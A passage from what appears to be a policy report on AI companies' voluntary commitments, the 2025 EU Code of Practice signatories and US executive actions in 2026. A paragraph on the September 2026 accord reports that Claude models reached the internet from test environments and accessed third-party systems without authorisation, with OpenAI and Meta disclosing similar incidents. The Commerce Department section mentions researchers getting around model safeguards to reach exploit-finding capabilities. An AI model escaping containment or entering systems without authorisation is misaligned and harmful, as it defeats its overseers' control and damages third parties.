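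King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry. Joseph Rees studied that industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant operator who ignored the institute therefore risked inspection by a regulator that could close the plant. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in the result. They add that nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the institute's success.

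### What a bad reputation costs in Washington

The evidence so far mostly concerns penalties. Policy ambition can make a company answer its critics only if ignoring them reduces the company's influence, and there is reasonable evidence that it sometimes does. In *Blacklisted Businesses* (2016), McDonnell and Werner found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the firm's donations, Congress invited it to testify less often, and the government awarded it fewer contracts.

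The loss of contracts is the most telling of these results because it costs the company revenue, whereas a politician can return a cheque to make a point and still take the company's calls. McDonnell and Werner also test whether the damage depends on the boycott's media coverage, the issue's political prominence, and the firm's status. Timing probably matters too. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, notes in its introduction to an interview with McDonnell that in election years politicians are especially careful to keep their distance from companies with a poor reputation.

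Activists choose which companies to target, so it is hard to tell whether a boycott caused a company to lose political support. A company that has just caused an oil spill, for example, may lose allies in Congress even if nobody organises a boycott. Boycotts also attract much more attention than most criticism of AI developers' safety practices. Few senators will hear about a researcher's complaint that a developer published a model's test results three weeks late.

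Reputation may also work in a company's favour. *Gaining Access by Doing Good* (Werner, 2015) argues that officials cannot investigate every firm that wants a hearing, so they judge firms by their reputation for social responsibility. Werner therefore expects firms with better reputations to get more access. However, he measures how responsible a firm appears to be, and a firm can improve its image without changing much else. Firms with good reputations may also be better at lobbying in general, which could itself get them more access.

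Researchers in Europe have questioned how much corporate social responsibility (CSR) helps companies gain political access. Van den Broek's *CSR Opens Political Doors* argues that the relationship in the EU is less simple than people assume. Kollman and Favotto's *In Good Company?*, a study of the UK, notes that policymakers already meet businesses more than other groups. A large company that can get a meeting whatever its reputation has less reason to improve it.

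Together, the studies of boycotts and reputation support only the first step of the second prediction. They suggest that officials favor companies with better reputations, but not that companies change their safety practices to win that favor. To show the second step, a researcher would need to find companies that make expensive changes only when they want something from officials.

The fourth prediction, that companies adjust to whoever is in power, has even less support. Werner expects officials' party to affect how much they reward a good reputation, which would give companies a reason to adjust. The 33/50 programme ran under both a Republican and a Democratic president, so it might have provided a direct test, but Innes and Sam analyse only the decision to join in 1991, before the presidency changed parties.

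### Modest steps and the demand for a law

A company that wants to prevent a law has to persuade the people who would demand it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Learning about fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In their 2017 working paper, they had reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part.

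These experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of polluters, because the researchers controlled what people learned about companies' efforts. But they measured only what people said they wanted. An official who reads about a voluntary programme in a survey may react differently after a front-page accident and a week of calls from campaigners.

The result supports the third prediction, because it suggests that companies can weaken the demand for a law without drastic action. It fits the second prediction less well. If the benefit depends on the whole industry taking part, a company gains more from organising a joint pledge modest enough for its most reluctant competitor to sign than from answering a critic on its own.

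Voluntary action could also make a law more likely. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) contrasts this possibility with the idea that voluntary action reduces public support for legislation. It is plausible for AI, because a developer that runs an expensive safety test on every model makes it harder for its competitors to tell legislators that the test is impossible. A company might even volunteer in the hope of bringing about a law that burdens its rivals.

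### What carries over to AI

The most transferable lesson is that promises need someone to check them. Short and Toffel find that plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were watching, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, shows how little a pledge may achieve when nobody is. An AI company's safety framework resembles that code in that the company decides for itself what counts as meeting it. The resemblance is weaker where SB 53 applies, but even there a company can write a framework that is hard to violate.

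Innes and Sam could compare 165 participants with 160 non-participants, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Suppose that six developers receive the same criticism, that three of them have a lot at stake politically, and that exactly three respond. Even if politics had nothing to do with it, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three responders were the three with the most at stake, and a 1 in 2 chance that at least two of them were. We therefore cannot conclude much from comparisons between AI companies alone, and need to rely more on evidence about timing and motive.

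There are so few AI companies that a joint pledge could cover nearly the whole industry, which is close to the condition where Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. But if one large company refused to join, it would leave a much bigger gap than one chemical firm among 1,500 would.

Officials also depend on a few developers for technical advice, and sometimes for the models themselves. This dependence should weaken the effect that McDonnell and Werner found. A government can buy office furniture from another supplier after a boycott, but it may have only two or three suppliers of leading AI models. A bad reputation is probably a greater risk for a smaller developer that officials could easily do without.

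Measurement is a harder problem. American chemical plants had to report their releases in pounds every year, and King and Lenox still had to correct for toxicity, plant size and line of business to tell who was improving. They remark that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable record of how much an AI company reduced the chance of a catastrophe last year. Researchers can count reports, tests and delays, but these are closer to the chemical code's management practices than to its members' emissions, and a company might do well on all of them without becoming safer.

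AI also changes faster than the chemical industry. King and Lenox had seven years of data from after Responsible Care began, and the association took over a decade to add outside verification. A leading AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a company can replace a model before anyone has checked whether the company fixed the fault a critic complained about. But Innes and Sam found that at least 70% of 33/50's effect on pollution came in the program's first year. If AI companies respond to political pressure in the same way, the effect may be visible soon.

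The polluters also faced settled laws. The Clean Air Act and its inspectors were already in place when the EPA invited firms to join 33/50, so those firms knew a good deal about what they had to lose. AI companies face rules that officials are still writing or have just begun to enforce, and they have hardly any record of compliance for regulators to judge. At least until enforcement becomes routine, they should therefore care less than the polluters did about their standing with inspectors and more about shaping the law, which is the motive for which the evidence from other industries is weakest.

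## The 2025 EU Code of Practice and who signed it

In July 2025 the European Commission asked every provider of general-purpose AI models to sign the Code of Practice, preferably before 1 August. The text and the date were the same for everyone, so some companies must have signed and others not because of differences in the companies or their circumstances. Few other events in AI policy allow such a direct comparison, though this one covers only about seven large companies, and each decided only once.

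### What the three chapters require

The Transparency chapter requires signatories to fill in a standard form for each model, with details such as its training data, its intended uses, and the computing power and energy used to train it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company must keep this documentation for at least ten years, give it to the AI Office on request, and send businesses that build on the model the information they need within 14 days. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk.

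The Copyright chapter, which contains five of the Code's 40 measures (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), restricts how companies gather training data. A signatory's web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, may not get around paywalls. They must obey machine-readable notices from site owners who do not want their work used, and must skip websites that European authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers. The company must also reduce the risk that its model reproduces protected works, and must give rights holders a way to submit complaints.

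The Safety and Security chapter, or safety chapter for short, applies only to models with systemic risk and is far more demanding. Its text, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, takes a signatory through roughly these steps:

1. Write a safety framework that defines measurable risk tiers, for example levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that none of the company's models has reached. The company must describe the safeguards each tier calls for and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far.
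2. Before releasing a model, identify its risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company may go ahead only once it judges the risks acceptable.
3. Give the AI Office the framework, unredacted, within five business days of adopting it, and a report on each model before release.
4. After release, monitor the model, give independent evaluators free access to it, and report serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

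According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, every signatory must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Some of these duties would substantially change how a company works if it had not already adopted them. For instance, the company must give evaluators access to versions of the model with minimal safeguards, unless equally safe models are already available. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter sets a standard far beyond current industry practice.

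The chapter also leaves a lot to the company. A signatory chooses and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" are open to interpretation, so two companies could sign the same text in good faith and do rather different things. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret just one of the chapter's commitments. That commitment concerns who inside a company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risk.

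Outsiders will also see less than the AI Office does. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents published summaries of frameworks and model reports as a firm requirement. But according to the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies must publish summaries only when this is needed to reduce risks, and some models are exempt. Critics may therefore have to rely on the AI Office to find out whether a signatory kept its word.

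### Who lobbied and what changed

Work on the Code began in September 2024 and involved more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office chose the people who led the drafting for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. Companies could comment on each draft but did not write it.

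The third draft, from March 2025, had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. It left out key performance indicators, which are fixed measures of whether a company is meeting a commitment. The European Commission (2025) told stakeholders not to expect them in the final version either. The drafters tightened the reporting duties instead, so the AI Office would learn more about what companies did but would have no agreed scale for grading it.

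In a press release that the IAPP quotes, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe said that the final code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the AI Act. He conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Civil society groups and safety advocates complained that the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies.

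Several members of the European Parliament agreed with the second complaint. In a letter, they accused the Commission of allowing public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute and the rules on assessing and reducing risk to be weakened. They also objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on the changes. One of them, Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said that model providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code.

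Companies also tried to delay the law behind the Code. Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, reports that a group representing Apple, Google and Meta, along with several European companies, asked the EU to postpone the AI Act by at least two years. The EU refused. Forty large businesses signed a "Stop the Clock" petition that also asked for a pause.

This record shows that the industry had influence, but not which company obtained which change. It also shows that lobbying against the rules did not determine whether a company would sign the Code. The group that requested a delay represented both Google and Meta. Google signed, although it had at first opposed the Code as too harsh (Whitwam, 2025, *Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*), while Meta refused.

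### What a signature buys and what refusing costs

In its questions and answers on signing the Code, the European Commission (2025) promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they do what the Code sets out, and to show good faith towards new signatories. Signatories therefore know roughly what the AI Office will look for, and their first shortcomings are likely to lead to a conversation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

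Signing also gives companies access to the AI Office, which chairs a Signatory Taskforce that most signatories have joined. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* describes it as a forum for discussing how to apply the commitments in practice, where members may comment on draft guidance. The advantage is modest, because the taskforce need only meet once a year and the AI Office still holds public consultations. But it should appeal to a company with policy ambitions, since guidance will determine what many of the Code's vaguer phrases mean.

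A company that refuses to sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the AI Act, and must report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the company to explain why those measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout their lifecycle, because the AI Office will know less about what it is doing.

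A company can sign the Code or withdraw its signature at any time, and signatories can decide again whether to take part whenever the Commission updates the text. Signing does not guarantee safety from enforcement, since adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties. Signing is therefore a fairly easy commitment to make, although a company that withdrew during an investigation would presumably attract attention.

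A company that simply disliked the code's terms could have declined to sign without comment, so a public refusal is harder to explain than a silent one.

### Who signed, and what they said

OpenAI promised early to sign the Code once it was ready, and Anthropic and Google had also committed by 30 July. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would probably sign. The Commission lists all four, along with Amazon, as signatories to the whole Code. In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI publicly described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This statement does not show how much OpenAI had changed.

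Signing probably required less change from some of these companies than the length of the safety chapter suggests, because they already had safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared companies' frameworks with the chapter's requirements. OpenAI's version dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, both before the Code was finished, and they did not necessarily meet the new standard.

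Google signed the Code with misgivings. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it hoped that the Code would help Europeans get "secure, first-rate AI tools", and claimed that AI could add 8% a year to Europe's economy by 2034. But it warned that the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe, and was particularly worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. It also promised to be "an active voice" for rules that favour innovation, so it evidently saw signing the Code as compatible with campaigning to loosen the rules.

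xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign the safety chapter. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes its statement that the company "supports AI safety" but regards other parts of the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. The Commission's response was that xAI would have to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. xAI's framework, called the Risk Management Framework, is dated 20 August 2025, about three weeks after the announcement.

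Meta had refused to sign the Code on 18 July. Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." Kaplan said that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He also said that Meta, like the businesses that had asked for a pause, feared the rules would throttle the development of advanced models in Europe. Most of this is an argument about policy, and Kaplan did not name a measure that Meta was unable to carry out.

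No major Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list of signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are missing, although the Future of Life Institute assesses their safety practices alongside those of the American companies. The list doesn't show why they didn't sign. They may expect little enforcement, plan to comply in another way, or never have seriously considered signing.

### What had changed by December 2026

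None of the large developers appears to have reversed its choice. The European Commission has published two versions of the signatory list, one with 21 names and the other with 28, and the only differences are among small firms. Meta is on neither list, and xAI is still signed up to the safety chapter only.

In July 2026, Meta did sign a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy in Europe, presented the decision in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* as a continuation of labelling work that Meta had announced in February 2024. Reinisch also warned against piling up labels and adding regulatory complexity. The European Commission (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories too. xAI was not on the list as of 18 November.

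The labelling code takes some work to follow. PPC Land (2026) explains that a company must add machine-readable marks to images, audio and video, using both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and must offer a free tool for detecting the marks. Meta announced its signature five days before the legal duty to mark such content took effect. When Meta refused to sign the general-purpose Code in 2025, by contrast, the Commission could not fine anyone under the corresponding rules for another year.

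The large developers have continued to sign pledges elsewhere. Meta and xAI joined a voluntary White House pledge in September 2026 (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, a French declaration that promises shutdown mechanisms for AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Meta and xAI therefore don't object to voluntary pledges on principle, but they may object to one that a regulator will use to check on them.

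### Six possible explanations

The table compares six differences between the companies or their circumstances with what the companies did in 2025. None of the six explains all the choices.

| Possible cause | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| EU revenue at risk | Google and Microsoft do a lot of business in Europe and signed | Meta does too, and refused. Anthropic, a much smaller company, signed |
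| Policy ambition in Brussels | Google promised to be an active voice and signed | Meta also campaigned over the rules, and refused |
| Copyright litigation | xAI objected to the copyright chapter | Copyright owners had sued Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all four signed that chapter |
| Open-weight releases | Meta and leading Chinese developers published models for anyone to download, and did not sign | Mistral did the same and signed. Meta later kept its flagships closed and still did not sign |
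| Disputes under other EU laws | Meta had complained for a year about European regulators | Google also had trouble launching AI products in Europe, and signed |
| Backing from the US administration | Washington attacked the Code, which made refusing safer | Every American developer had that backing, and most signed |

The case for open weights is stronger than its row in the table suggests. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The safety chapter may require a signatory to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks have become unacceptable, which could be hard for a company that has published the weights. This was a real concern in 2025 for Meta, whose Llama models had open weights.

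Meta has since opened a smaller model but kept its flagship closed, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). If open weights had been the main obstacle to signing, this change should have made signing easier, yet Meta has not signed. However, Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of its newest models and may have wanted to keep that option. Publishing them would not exempt it from the AI Act's heavier duties, as the earlier article *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out.

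A company in a dispute with the Commission under another law might sign the code to improve relations, or might decide that cooperating would gain it nothing. In 2024 Meta and others published a letter complaining that inconsistent decisions by European regulators left them unsure which data they could use for training, so Meta already believed that Europe treated it badly when it refused to sign.

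Later cases cannot have caused that refusal, but they show that the conflict continued. In July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the design of Facebook and Instagram was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act. In December it accused Meta of failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements, according to AFP's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026). Meta had signed the labelling code between the two accusations, so credibility earned under one EU law may not help a company much under another.

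In February 2025, before the companies decided whether to sign, Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris. When the Commission confirmed the Code that August, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. A company that expects its government to retaliate against European fines has less to fear from refusing. But this would explain why Meta refused while Google and Microsoft signed only if Meta expected more government help than they did, and there is no clear evidence of that.

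### Why Meta's large exposure did not make it sign

Meta is the hard case for the political explanation because it has so much to lose in Europe. PPC Land puts Meta's worldwide revenue at $56.31 billion for the first quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the AI Act's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of nearly $7 billion.

The value of signing depends on how much it lowers the chance of a fine, as well as on the size of the fine. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta could satisfy the AI Office almost as well without signing, so that signing would lower the chance of a maximum fine by only one percentage point. Signing would then save Meta about $68 million in expected fines, but a delayed launch or a constraint on how it trains its models could easily cost more. Nobody outside Meta knows what figure its lawyers would have used, or whether they thought signing would lower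 the risk at all.

Meta refused to sign the Code, but the AI Act binds it regardless. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect for signatories and non-signatories alike. Meta also had its own safety framework, and version 1.1 is dated 14 July 2025, four days before Kaplan's statement. So Meta's refusal does not contradict the prediction that exposed companies comply with binding demands. We would need evidence that Meta neglected its legal duties to contradict that prediction.

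Policy ambition may explain how Meta refused to sign the Code better than exposure explains why it refused. Meta could have stayed silent, or signed only the safety chapter as xAI did. Instead, a senior executive denounced the whole Code two weeks before the AI Act's duties began and sided with companies that wanted a delay. A company does this if it hopes to change the rules by building opposition to them. It then needs allies in national governments and in Washington more than it needs the AI Office's trust. The prediction that ambitious companies make more voluntary commitments applies only to those that seek influence by earning policymakers' trust. Meta may have been just as ambitious but sought influence by building opposition.

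If signing and refusing to sign both count as evidence that a company wants influence, then no decision could count against policy ambition as a cause. The explanation is testable only if it predicts in advance whether a company will sign, for example from whether the company already has allies in the AI Office or in the White House.

### Why xAI signed the safety chapter

xAI's choice is puzzling for a different reason. Its record gives officials little cause to trust its promises on safety. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform. This came after the signature and concerns a different kind of harm from the four dangers that the chapter singles out. Still, one might have expected such a company to avoid the most demanding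 chapter and sign the easier ones.

The safety chapter may have been easier for xAI to accept than the copyright chapter. A company that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework and picks its own criteria for acceptable risk, while the copyright chapter limits which websites its crawlers can use. A rule about training data can affect every model a company builds, but a framework may change very little if the company sets its risk tiers high enough.

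xAI may also have wanted to borrow credibility. King and Lenox suspected poor performers in the chemical industry of joining Responsible Care for this reason, and a signature on a respected safety code could help a company with a bad reputation in the same way. If so, xAI had at least as much to gain in 2026 from signing the labelling code, after the scandal over manipulated images, and it did not sign. It could also simply have meant what it said about supporting AI safety. The framework it adopted in August 2025 fits all three accounts. The AI Office, which can see the unredacted version and ask how xAI applies it, is in a better position to choose between them.

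### Too few companies and too many causes

Of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, only Meta refused outright to sign the code. Any trait unique to Meta will therefore seem to explain the refusal perfectly, even if it had nothing to do with the decision. If a researcher tested six irrelevant traits, each belonging to exactly one of the seven companies, picked at random, the chance that at least one belonged to Meta would be 1 − (6/7)^6, or about 60%.

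Even if xAI counts as a partial refusal, chance could still easily produce a misleading match. If each of six irrelevant traits belonged to two companies picked at random, there would be about a 25% chance that at least one trait belonged to exactly Meta and xAI. Founder control matches this pair, but with so few cases the match might be luck. Statistical controls don't solve the problem either, because a formula with a weight for each of six causes, plus a constant, has seven adjustable numbers and can usually fit any seven decisions.

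The causes are also hard to separate. Meta's size gives it European revenue, lobbyists in Brussels and disputes under several laws at the same time, so comparing it with a smaller developer cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Comparing Meta with Google removes some of the difficulty, but does not control for their founders' power, their plans for open models or their relations with Washington.

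Comparing Meta's two decisions is more informative. Meta refused one code in July 2025 and signed the labelling code in July 2026, although its founder, its dependence on Europe and the administration in Washington had stayed the same. None of those three alone can explain the difference. By July 2026, however, the labelling duties were days from taking effect, and Meta was already doing some of what the labelling code required. Both changes happened together, so the comparison cannot show whether Meta signed because a penalty was closer or because signing required less new work.

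## The same companies before Washington, 2023 to 2026

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, though it signed voluntary safety pledges at the White House in 2023 and 2026. Its founder and business were the same in each case, but the EU and the US government asked for different things, and what the US government wanted changed between 2023 and 2026.

### A pledge under Biden and a repeal under Trump

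In July 2023 seven AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. Their promises included testing models for dangers before release, marking AI-generated content and studying risks such as bias. xAI had just launched and had no model yet. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists the chipmaker Nvidia among eight companies that joined in a second round.

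Companies that made these promises could hope to influence upcoming rules. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order with testing and reporting requirements for AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration wanted fewer rules and faster development, so a reputation for caution became less useful to companies.

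It could even be a handicap. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026, then cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary reviews of new models would turn into licensing. One source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

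Anthropic, the developer that speaks most about such dangers, was already in a worse position. Earlier in 2026 the Department of War had labelled it a "supply chain risk" to national security, a designation that no American company had received before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Center for American Progress traces the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate a contract for AI services on classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for such services a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The dispute gave other companies a reason not to resemble Anthropic, but it is only indirect evidence about how labs respond to critics, because it was about a contract.

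But the administration was divided. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that a faction including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of his movement had asked for mandatory testing. A company that talked about safety could therefore please some people around Trump while annoying others.

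### The June order

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. It also requires officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

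The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order creates a government benchmark for telling when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a compulsory system would need.

The leaked draft had allowed 90 days for the review. Chatham House reports that lobbying cut this to 30. If so, AI companies got a weaker measure from people who already disliked regulation, and a record of answering critics probably did little to help them.

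OpenAI wanted more than a shorter review. On the day of the order, it published its own blueprint for federal rules, which would write recent and pending state laws into national law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the same week, and that two members of the House had a bipartisan draft bill. OpenAI was about to face a request from the same government whose policy it hoped to influence.

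### Anthropic withdraws two models and OpenAI holds one back

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

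The complaint behind the letter came from another company. Mayer Brown, a law firm, cites public reports that an American firm had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, one that gave users access to the models' full ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury secretary. The researchers' finding led to the withdrawal of two models within weeks at most, but only after someone with access to the government reported it to officials.

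The directive's legal basis was weak. Commerce had long said, in published opinions that companies relied on, that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

Commerce eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, while Anthropic was still widening access to Mythos 5 group by group. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards first. Anthropic did change its practice, but under compulsion.

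The episode also shows how much a company can lose from a government action in Washington without being fined. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A company with no revenue for that long would lose about 5.2% of its annual revenue, while the AI Act caps fines at 3%. Anthropic lost much less because it could still sell its older models. But the Commerce Department was able to impose the loss in a day with only a letter.

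OpenAI faced a milder version two weeks later. It had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models and showed them to the government beforehand. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners. Altman publicly called this "bad news". The Next Web reports that the government approved roughly 20 partners for the leading model, Sol, and that no American company had previously launched a frontier model to a government-approved list. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

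Both political motives can explain why OpenAI agreed. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so refusing looked dangerous. It also said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", which would have been hard to do while refusing a request about the current release. The dates fit either motive, and OpenAI may also have shared the government's worry about the model.

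### Why critics call this licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, although the government had disclaimed any power to license models. Conner's reasoning, set out in the Center for American Progress article, is that a licensing authority decides what standard a product must meet, who may have it early and when it may go on general sale. Between June and August the administration took control of all three for the most powerful models. No single step amounted to a licence, but a developer that declined a "voluntary" request now had to consider that its model might be the next one placed under export controls.

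The framework that the June order called for did little to clarify the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in early August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, meant to end the confusion. The government kept the framework private, and smaller developers were unhappy about it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

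That last uncertainty also affects the EU. In early June, Anthropic offered it access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the export controls ended the offer within days. US controls may therefore prevent a company from satisfying the AI Office even when it wants to.

There are reasons not to call this licensing. A licence normally applies to every company that sells the product, but the known cases involve two developers in one month. OpenAI described its limited release as a "short-term step", and the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, instead emphasises an order that relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. That may describe the system better, because an applicant for a licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

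Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". When approval is discretionary, a developer cannot comply in advance with criteria it has not seen, so it has reason to stay on good terms with officials, show them its models early, and quickly fix whatever they complain about. It has much less reason to answer a researcher whose concern officials do not share.

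### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Over the summer, several developers admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed third-party systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. On 29 September, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House, and afterwards he and six of them signed a pledge. The six executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, by then part of his rocket company SpaceX.

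The pledge has two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and most other reports use the title White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text takes up a single page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

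1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
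3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord states that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, but it contains no penalties or dates. Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

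The pledge probably committed the companies to little that was new. Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. The external audit is the most demanding of the four points, because an auditor might find problems. But the company picks the auditor, and the findings go to its own board. None of the four points requires the company to share the findings with a regulator or the public, whereas the EU Code's safety chapter requires reports to the AI Office.

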